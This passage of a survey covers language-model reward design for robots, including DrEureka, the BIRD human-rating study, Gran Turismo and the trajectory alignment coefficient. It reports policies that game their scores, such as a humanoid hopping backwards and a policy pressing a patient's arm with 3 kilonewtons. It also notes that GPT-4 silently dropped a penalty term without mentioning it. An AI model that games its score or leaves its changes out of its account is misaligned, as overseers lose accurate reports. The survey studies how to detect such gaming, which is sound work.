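GPT-4 explained each choice in a comment. For instance, it chose small changes in gravity to simulate gentle slopes, and kept surface bounciness low because the robot was running, not bouncing.

The test changes one property at a time, so a policy that works with weak motors and with a heavy load may still fail when it faces both at once. This is one reason to choose ranges well inside the limits, as GPT-4 did. Policies trained on the full ranges reached 1.43 metres per second on the real robot, while those trained on GPT-4's ranges averaged 1.66 metres per second and exerted less torque at the hip.

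GPT-4 did badly without the measured limits. When it received only the names of the properties, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that the researchers counted them as not moving. Many of these immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off. The average speed was 0.09 metres per second. Giving GPT-4 the values in the "tested" column without the results did not help, and the average speed was 0.08 metres per second. Ma and colleagues take the failure without limits as evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the ranges in the robot's public code.

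Picking ranges at random within the measured limits gave a speed of 0.98 metres per second. GPT-4's knowledge of physics therefore seems to help, but only once the simulator has supplied the scale of each property.

### Speeds on the track

The researchers measured speed on a five-metre indoor track. They trained three policies with different random seeds for every configuration, all in simulation.

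| Reward | Randomization | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.00 m/s | 0.00 m |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

The first and fourth rows use the same human-designed randomization but different rewards, and their speeds are almost equal, at 1.32 and 1.35 metres per second. So most of DrEureka's speed advantage over the human design appears to come from the randomization, not the reward. The comparison isn't perfect, because the policy trained with the human reward had to learn many speeds through a gradually harder curriculum, while the one trained with the DrEureka reward had to learn only one. In simulation, the policy trained with the DrEureka reward learned faster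 and reached a higher level of performance, while the one trained with the human reward made little progress without the curriculum.

The best configuration reached 1.83 metres per second on the robot. Ma and colleagues identified it only after testing all 16 configurations there. They could not have picked it in simulation, because each policy had trained under its own simulated physics, so the scores were not comparable. They list the lack of a way to choose the best policy in advance as a limitation. Someone who trained a single configuration and put it on the robot should expect a speed closer to 1.66 metres per second.

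Neither the reward search nor GPT-4 had used speed on the track, so it is a held-out measure for the average policy, but not for the best policy, which the researchers chose by that speed. In the paper's introduction, they report a 34% speed advantage over the human design across several surfaces. This figure appears to refer to the best policy, the only one they also tested on pavement, on artificial grass and with socks on the robot's feet.

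The best-of-16 figure is more fairly compared with two numerical searches that also tested 16 configurations on the robot. These kept the DrEureka reward and chose only the randomization. Bayesian optimisation reached 1.28 metres per second and took 20 hours. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples from a distribution and moves it towards the best results, reached 1.46 and took 10 hours. DrEureka took three hours. Both searches started from the measured limits and, unlike DrEureka, used the results of earlier tests on the robot.

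These results all concern speed and distance. The hip torque measurements compare different randomizations with the same reward, so they don't show whether the safety instructions reduced strain on the motors.

### Turning a cube

The second robot was the LEAP Hand, a low-cost hand with 16 joints, which had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds without seeing it. With the human design, the hand turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and never dropped it. The DrEureka policies averaged 4.67 radians but dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average. The best of them turned it by 9.39 radians, one and a half turns, and held on for the full 20 seconds.

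In the introduction, Ma and colleagues describe the best result as nearly 300% more rotation, but it is nearly three times as much, or 190% more. The average is again a better guide than the best result, and it shows a trade-off between turning the cube and keeping hold of it. The task leaves little room for error, so most policies did either very well or very badly.

The task score counted rotation only up to 0.25 radians per second. Ma and colleagues set this cap before the search began because the simulator sometimes reported absurdly high rotation speeds. Without it, the search could have selected rewards whose policies produced many such false readings.

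The winning reward does not include the cap. Before penalties, it gives 0.25 for turning at 0.25 radians per second and 0.78 for turning at 1 radian per second. Ma and colleagues write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning faster than the cap, which contradicts their printed code. The mismatch did no obvious harm, and the best policy turned the cube almost twice as far as the capped score could count. But the printed reward also lacks the human version's penalties on torque and mechanical work, and the experiment did not measure either quantity.

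### Walking on a ball

In the third task, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball 86 centimetres across. Nobody had designed a reward or randomization for this, so there is no human design for comparison. The simulator could not model a soft ball, so it treated the ball as rigid. Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 about this difference and asked it to compensate when choosing the physics parameters.

The score was how long the robot stayed on the ball, which is hard to game because the robot must balance to stay on. One revision by GPT-4 raised the average task score over a training run from 116 to 408, mainly by changing the form of the height reward and increasing the penalty on jerky actions.

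In the laboratory, the real robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation. Ma and colleagues attribute the shorter simulated time to the pushes and varied physics in the simulation. A person held the real robot on a loose strap, kept level so that it could not lift the robot. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot once stayed on the ball for more than four minutes over grass, pavement and wooden bridges. It also recovered when someone kicked the ball. The outdoor runs are demonstrations, not an average over repeated trials, but the robot couldn't have stayed on a real ball for minutes by relying on an error in the simulator.

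The instructions for this task also contained human knowledge. GPT-4 was told to penalise jittery actions that might burn out the motors, with a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for any torque term. GPT-4 left a torque term out of the final reward and penalised large and sudden actions instead.

People who design rewards still have to deliberately protect the hardware. The quadruped reward in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* penalizes force at the feet, which softens each step and lowers the risk of damage.

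Some newer systems use demonstrations to check the requirements a language model writes. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose rules for a gait in a formal language for statements about time. The system uses recorded expert movements to set the numbers in those rules and drops any rule the experts consistently break. The reward then measures how well the robot satisfies the remaining rules. This could catch a mistaken safety rule before training, but the researchers have tested it only in simulation, with friction and motor properties randomized.

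### Two people watch 257 clips

Most reward searches are not tested on a real robot, so the next way to find their mistakes is to watch the simulated one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which compares reward-search methods on the BIRD benchmark, reports a systematic check of this kind. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies, covering 22 tasks. They judged each clip for completion (whether the robot had done the task) and usually also for naturalness (whether it had done the task in the way they expected).

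Both raters had co-written the paper and knew the tasks well. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. They gave 300 usable ratings, and only 24 clips had completion ratings from both of them.

The table compares completion ratings with the benchmarks' own measures of success, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
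|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (tabletop tasks) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (mostly simple locomotion) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The correlation between scores and human ratings is weak for both Assistax and HumanoidBench, but the raters were too generous in Assistax and harsher than the score in HumanoidBench. Assistax tasks include using a robot arm to feed a patient or scratch an itch. The arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place, so their ratings were based on poorer information than the score. In HumanoidBench, the score rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not recognise as walking or crawling.

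These correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, so its interval, from 0.04 to 0.47, reflects variation between clips, not between tasks.

### Hopping backwards

*HumanoidBench* (2024) is a set of simulated tasks for the Unitree H1 humanoid, fitted with two dexterous hands. Its reference reward for walking multiplies measures of posture, low effort and forward speed, with a target speed of one metre per second. An attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a return of 700 counts as success.

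The BIRD researchers rated 67 learned policies, nine of which earned more than 75% of the reference reward. They judged all nine unnatural, and they describe high-scoring robots that flailed as they moved. Nine in 67 is a poor guide to how often policies score high but move unnaturally, because the researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores.

The 75% mark may also be below HumanoidBench's own threshold for success, a return of 700. For the ratings, the researchers divided each return by that threshold. If the 75% mark uses the same scale, a policy could pass with a return of 525.

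Low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one. So the clips don't show that searching for a higher score made the movement worse. The learning algorithm may struggle to produce a normal gait on this robot under any of the rewards. The HumanoidBench paper had described similar trouble with policies trained directly on the benchmark's rewards. In a running task with hurdles, for example, the humanoid learned to brace itself against a hurdle instead of jumping over it.

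The BIRD researchers wrote two policies by hand to check whether the learner or the score was at fault. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Nobody would call either behaviour walking or crawling, yet both policies earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned ones. This is stronger evidence of a flawed score than the nine clips because it doesn't depend on what the learner found.

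A better simulator would not help with the backwards hop, because the walking task measures speed along a fixed direction in the world, and a robot can move in that direction while facing backwards. Rocking probably earns reward because the formula computes reward for each step separately, so each forward swing counts as progress even though the next swing cancels it.

When comparing methods, the researchers scored the final HumanoidBench policies by average forward speed instead of the reference reward. A robot that rocks in place would score close to zero, since its forward and backward movements cancel out. A robot that faces backwards while hopping forward along the course at the right speed would still score well. Measuring which way the robot faces would catch this, but many other strange gaits would still pass. Most of the searches ranked their HumanoidBench candidates by the reference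 reward, so they used neither average forward speed nor facing direction to screen out such gaits.

### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

In the study's most serious case, a policy for the Assistax itch-scratching task scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The BIRD researchers, citing an international standard for robots that work beside people, say this is enough to cause severe pain.

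The policy did badly on a second Assistax reward, which represents the patient's preferences. That reward acted as a held-out measure and showed a possible problem that the reference reward did not.

The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it adds up its terms over 1,000 steps, so hundreds of good steps can outweigh one dangerous moment. The researchers' score for this benchmark has the same weakness. It is the share of steps on which the tool is on target with an acceptable force, so a one-step spike in force would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points. A limit on peak force would rule out the policy, as a torque limit did in the earlier example.

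Part of the 3-kilonewton force may be an artefact, because simulators can produce brief force spikes when they resolve a collision. A real arm with limited motors might never press that hard. A designer would still want the search to reject the policy until someone had checked the force, but the score did little to make that happen.

### Disagreements about style

The two raters agreed more about whether a robot had completed its task than about whether it had moved naturally, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.54 (the latter based on 17 clips). They were highly confident in all of their naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, but in 60% for Meta-World and 47% for Assistax. People can easily tell when a humanoid isn't walking normally, but a robot arm has no single normal way to close a drawer.

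For some of these clips, a low naturalness rating may therefore reflect taste more than a flaw in the reward. Even individual raters, when shown a clip again without warning, repeated their naturalness rating only 62% of the time, compared with 84% for completion. A search that ranked arm movements by one person's naturalness ratings would fit its rewards partly to noise.

Across all the benchmarks, the raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion and rated only 11 of these (15%) as clearly unnatural. The same people gave both ratings while watching the same videos, so the two ratings may not be independent.

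The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as language models get better at designing rewards, unless naturalness becomes part of the score or the feedback. Their ratings don't test this prediction, because the researchers did not compare naturalness between early and late rounds of the same search.

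## Replacing or checking the score: people, vision models and preferences

People can recognise a natural gait, but nobody has a good formula for one. A search can therefore rank its candidates by how a person, or a vision model from video, rates the trained robot. The search then favours behaviour that is rated highly, which may not be what the designer needs. Other remedies keep the task score and add a separate check on the reward or the trained policy.

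### Written comments from a person

In one Eureka experiment, Ma and colleagues dropped the task score and had a person guide the simulated humanoid by typing comments in everyday language. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

| Round | The person's comment | GPT-4's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It moves in squat jumps | Reward alternating legs and an upright torso, penalise jumping |
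| 2 | It walks like a duck, with a low torso | Reward height and uprightness more, penalise a low torso |
| 3 | It hops on one foot | Penalise uneven use of the legs and fast rotation |
| 4 | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared | Restore the penalty |

The jump, the duck walk and the hop all moved the humanoid forward, so any of them might have passed on a distance-based score. The fourth comment came from reading the code, because GPT-4 had dropped the penalty without mentioning it.

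The person missed another error. One term was meant to penalise the robot for having its feet off the ground, but the two numbers it uses are forces at joints, not at the feet, so the term probably did nothing. Someone watching the robot can't spot a broken term if the other terms produce a good gait.

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had not taken part in the research. One video showed this humanoid, and the other showed the best humanoid from an ordinary Eureka search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, whose gait Ma and colleagues describe as safer and more stable. It ran somewhat more slowly, so a search that ranked by speed would have picked the other one. However, the students compared only one pair of policies, so the study doesn't show how reliably comments lead to a better gait.

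The main drawback is the human time required. An ordinary Eureka search has 80 candidates, so a person who spends a minute on each needs 80 minutes and has to be available after every round of training. A batch of 16 has 120 possible pairs, so comparing them all at a minute each takes ten hours over five rounds. Commenting on one policy per round takes five minutes in total, but the search then tries only five rewards.

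REvolve, in its original form, ranks rewards by human preferences, which takes people's time. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues try to reduce that time by giving a language model people's feedback on videos and asking it for better rewards. They tested the method with synthetic preferences, which a program generates. Such a test can show how many answers a method needs, but not whether people's answers would lead to the right behaviour.

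### Gran Turismo: a model compares, a person comments

A vision-language model takes in images or video as well as text, so it can do most of the watching. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used one to design rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. (The first author, Michel Ma, is not the Ma who led the Eureka work.) The system had to produce a driver that wins races, follows the rules and shows good sportsmanship. Each round has five steps:

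1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards. It gets the task description and a list of the game's variables, but not the game's code.
2. A filter checks the rewards against the preferences collected so far and keeps five.
3. The system trains a driver on each of the five, for a fifth of the full training time.
4. GPT-4.1 receives video and recorded data for each of the ten possible pairs and picks the better driver. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking.
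5. A person comments on the top driver. GPT-4o gets the comment, the winning reward and a summary of its training.

Over four rounds, the model makes 40 comparisons and the person comments on four drivers. Training takes far longer than either. Full training takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so each run is shortened to about two days.

The search uses GPT-4.1's preferences to select drivers, so Ma and colleagues needed another measure for the final drivers, which they trained in full. They ran 100 four-lap races in which the driver started last, behind 19 computer-controlled cars. Because some drivers had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, a driver counted as last if it spent too long off the track or touching other cars. Each limit was the worst result among five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy is a Sony agent that has beaten top human players, and experts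 had refined its reward by hand.

Ma and colleagues ran each version of the search ten times:

| | Person comments | Person comments, one reward per round | Language model comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final drivers within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Placed better than GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best driver's average distance to the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

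For comparison, GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, and an expert human player averaged 549. Chance could easily explain the difference between three and one in the second row, but not the difference between ten and three in the first. When a language model wrote the comments, the search could still produce a very fast driver, but most of the drivers it produced broke the limits.

The limits worked as a held-out measure because the search never ranked drivers by them. They are crude, since time in contact with other cars does not indicate who caused the contact.

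To test GPT-4.1's judgement, ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of drivers from the searches using only video. People agreed with each other 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time. Its agreement was 71% with only the recorded data and 63% with only video, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 therefore relied mostly on the recorded data. The test measured agreement with people's impressions of a video, which can also be wrong.

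A judge is most useful when there is no score. Ma and colleagues asked for one driver that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible. A person judged that one search was enough to produce each, though it was unclear how close to optimal the drivers were.

### Rating each part of an instruction

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, one of the methods in the BIRD comparison. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, then uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, with a reason for each score. The candidate with the highest average wins the round. GPT-5 then revises the reward and any subtask whose wording was too vague.

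In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while staying in contact. Early in the search, the robot delivered the package every time, but it pushed with its torso. GPT-5 gave the subtask about hand placement 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

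so a robot with one hand off the box earned nothing for moving it forward. A success rate could not have prompted this change, because it was already at its maximum.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the final policies for how well they followed their instructions. On the package task, this alignment rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68 during the search. Eureka's rating was 0.28, and its robot threw the package. The table shows averages over all the tasks.

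| Tasks | Method | Alignment rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, each method did better on the kind of measure it had used for selection. The alignment rating comes from a different model than the one RDA uses in its search, but both are OpenAI models and may misread the same videos in the same way. Human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

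Video feedback seems to cause most of the improvement. On two tasks, Lee and colleagues started with a version of Eureka that continues training from its best earlier policy. Adding analysis of recorded attempts raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

RDA's measure also changes during the search. When GPT-5 makes a subtask stricter, the same behaviour may score lower than it did a round earlier. RDA returns the best reward from all rounds, so an early reward with an easy list of subtasks could beat a better one from a later round. Rating the top candidates again on the last list would fix this without more training.

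### When video is not enough

Video does not show some of the most important quantities. In the BIRD study, even people's ratings tracked benchmark scores only weakly on tasks that involve touching a patient and on humanoid walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that vision-language models will have the same difficulty, and recommends giving them the missing numbers, such as speed. The Gran Turismo results support this advice. RDA's judge also used numbers in the package task, where it cited contact readings of 0.14 and 0.25 as evidence that the hands were barely touching the box.

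The BIRD researchers also found that their own model had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. A person noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again.

Giving the judge more data brings back part of the original problem. A judge can penalize a force of 3 kilonewtons only if someone has recorded forces and included them in its input.

### A language model writes the score

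LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, has a language model write the task score as well as the reward. The model reads a plain-language description of the robot and the goal, proposes a measure of success and turns it into code. It does this three times to produce three programs, called analysers. Each analyser selects the best candidate in every batch by its own measure, and the majority choice wins. The analysers stay fixed for the rest of the search.

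Voting helps only if the analysers make different mistakes. If each of the three chose correctly between two candidates 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if they always made the same errors. All three come from the same model and description, so they probably share some errors.

The researchers compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and running each system ten times per task. They judged the final policies by measures they had written, such as average forward speed. Eureka had used these measures to select its rewards and LEARN-Opt had not, which put LEARN-Opt at a disadvantage. LEARN-Opt's best rewards still roughly matched or beat Eureka's on most tasks. The largest difference was in opening a drawer, where Eureka failed almost completely.

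A language model can often write a usable score for a simple goal, but the score may not include what people forget. If told to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, a model will probably measure speed and leave out the gait, as the human designers did.

### Checking a reward against preferences

Training is the expensive part of testing a reward, so it helps to reject bad rewards beforehand. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between recorded attempts. If the person prefers attempt B to attempt A, the reward should give B the higher return. The coefficient is

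σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement.

Take four recorded runs of a walking robot and a reward equal to distance minus w times effort. The numbers are invented.

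| Run | Distance | Effort | Return, w = 0 | Return, w = 1 | Return, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 21 | 12 | 7.5 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

Suppose the designer has four preferences: B over A, B over C, C over A, and C over D. With w = 0, the reward agrees with two and disagrees with two, so σ = 0. With w = 1, it disagrees only with C over A, so σ = (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With w = 1.5, it agrees with all four, so σ = 1. At w = 1.125, A and C tie, so σ = 3/√(4 × 3) = 0.87.

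Doubling every weight doubles the returns but leaves σ unchanged, as it should. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that adding the kind of shaping that provably preserves the best policy does not change σ, as long as the attempts have the same distribution of starting states.

A perfect coefficient doesn't guarantee a good policy. Any w between 1.125 and 2 gives σ = 1 in this example, although the trained gaits could differ a lot. If none of the recorded robots rolls along the ground, the coefficient can't show whether the reward favours rolling. It also doesn't measure how easy the reward is to learn from. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise may match every preference and still give an untrained robot no signal to learn from.

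### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 people who worked with reinforcement learning compared pairs of reward functions for a hungry-and-thirsty grid world. They could see how an expert had ranked 12 recorded attempts. With only the reward formulas to compare, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than guessing. When they also saw the coefficient for each reward, they picked the better one 93% of the time and rated the work as less demanding.

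However, the study used the task score as the "expert" in place of a person's preferences. It shows that the coefficient helps people choose a reward that fits a known score, but not whether a person's preferences would have captured something the score leaves out.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder problem and used real preferences. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of LunarLander video clips. Eleven practitioners then tuned the game's eight reward weights to match that researcher's preferences. All eleven could see the return their reward gave to each attempt, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

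Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was only just significant (one-sided p = 0.042). The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The people in this group already had the numbers needed to calculate the coefficient, so it helped by summarising them.

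The work was still slow with the coefficient, as people changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version that a program can maximise directly. It matched or beat the standard method of learning a reward from preferences on three simulated tasks, and it produced more distinct driving styles in Gran Turismo 7. Once a program maximises the coefficient, a high value is no longer an independent check, but preferences that the program never used could provide one.

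The number of preferences needed depends on the task. In the small grid, results from 12 ranked attempts correlated strongly with results from 1,200. In Gran Turismo, it took about 100 preferences for the coefficient to predict which reward would train the better driver. Each search there collected at most 40, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the filter in step 2 had probably contributed little.

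### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that a written reward is an imperfect clue to what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in a 2017 paper called *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. If w is the true set of weights and w̃ the written one, then

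P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃; w))

where V(w̃; w) is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those environments, and β measures how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The design environment has no lava, so the designer never considers it. If the robot takes the reward literally, it treats lava as harmless. Under inverse reward design, the written reward provides no evidence about lava, because any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour during design.

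A cautious robot can then choose the route with the best worst case. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a route through lava takes 8 steps and a route around it takes 10. If crossing the lava could add anything from −10 to +10, the short route could total as little as −18. The long route always totals −10, so the robot takes it. In grid simulations, robots that planned this way mostly avoided the lava, while robots that followed the written reward often crossed it.

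The same caution would keep a robot away from a harmless new carpet. The method also assumes that the reward works as intended in the environment it was written for. The humanoid that hops backwards breaks that assumption, because it earns its reward in the simulator the reward was written for. Computing V for many possible rewards is quick in a grid, but for a walking robot each value could take a training run. None of the automated searches from AutoRL to ARBO treats its task score as uncertain in this way.

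### Safeguards within an ordinary search

A designer who keeps an ordinary task score can still make it harder to game. Evidence supports some of the usual advice on how to do this, while the rest is reasonable but lacks evidence.

A hard limit on torque or contact force stops a search from accepting a dangerous moment in exchange for extra speed. Facebook's search for video-quality rewards successfully used a limit on stalling, but the robot reward searches have not compared limits with weighted penalties. In Gran Turismo, the limits on collisions and leaving the track applied only to the final drivers. Applying them in every round would have been easy, but they could then no longer have served as a held-out check. DrEureka's safety instructions, which constrain the language model instead of the score, have passed one small test on a real robot.

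The designer can rank candidates on distance, torque and smoothness separately, and discard only those that another candidate beats on every measure. The designer then chooses a trade-off after seeing the options. The number of survivors grows quickly as measures are added. If the measures are unrelated, about 5 of 80 candidates survive with two measures and 13 with three. Nobody has tested whether separate ranking reduces gaming in a robot reward search.

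Held-out measures have caught problems such as the policy in BIRD that pressed too hard on a simulated patient's arm. A held-out measure should cover something the task score omits, and its results should stay out of the proposer's prompts. The agent can read the whole record even with a separate evaluator like ARBO's, so held-out results would have to be stored elsewhere.

A held-out measure gives less protection the more often the designer acts on its results. Suppose it catches 90% of rewards that game the task score, and the designer restarts the search whenever it catches one. If ten searches in a row each produced such a reward, the chance that at least one would get through is 65%. The designer could keep a second measure and use it only once, for the final decision.

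**Fresh seeds.** Retraining with the winning reward on new random seeds shows whether its score was luck, but not whether it was gaming the score. This is the best supported of these safeguards. LEARN-Opt tested every final reward on the seed used in the search and on four new ones. For the quadcopter and the drawer, some rewards did much better on the original seed than on the new ones.

A designer can watch the best policy from each round even when watching all 80 is impractical, but still needs plots of torque and contact force. The Gran Turismo experiment is the closest to a controlled test of this approach. Far more searches produced a driver within the limits when a person commented on only the top driver in each round than when a language model provided the comments.
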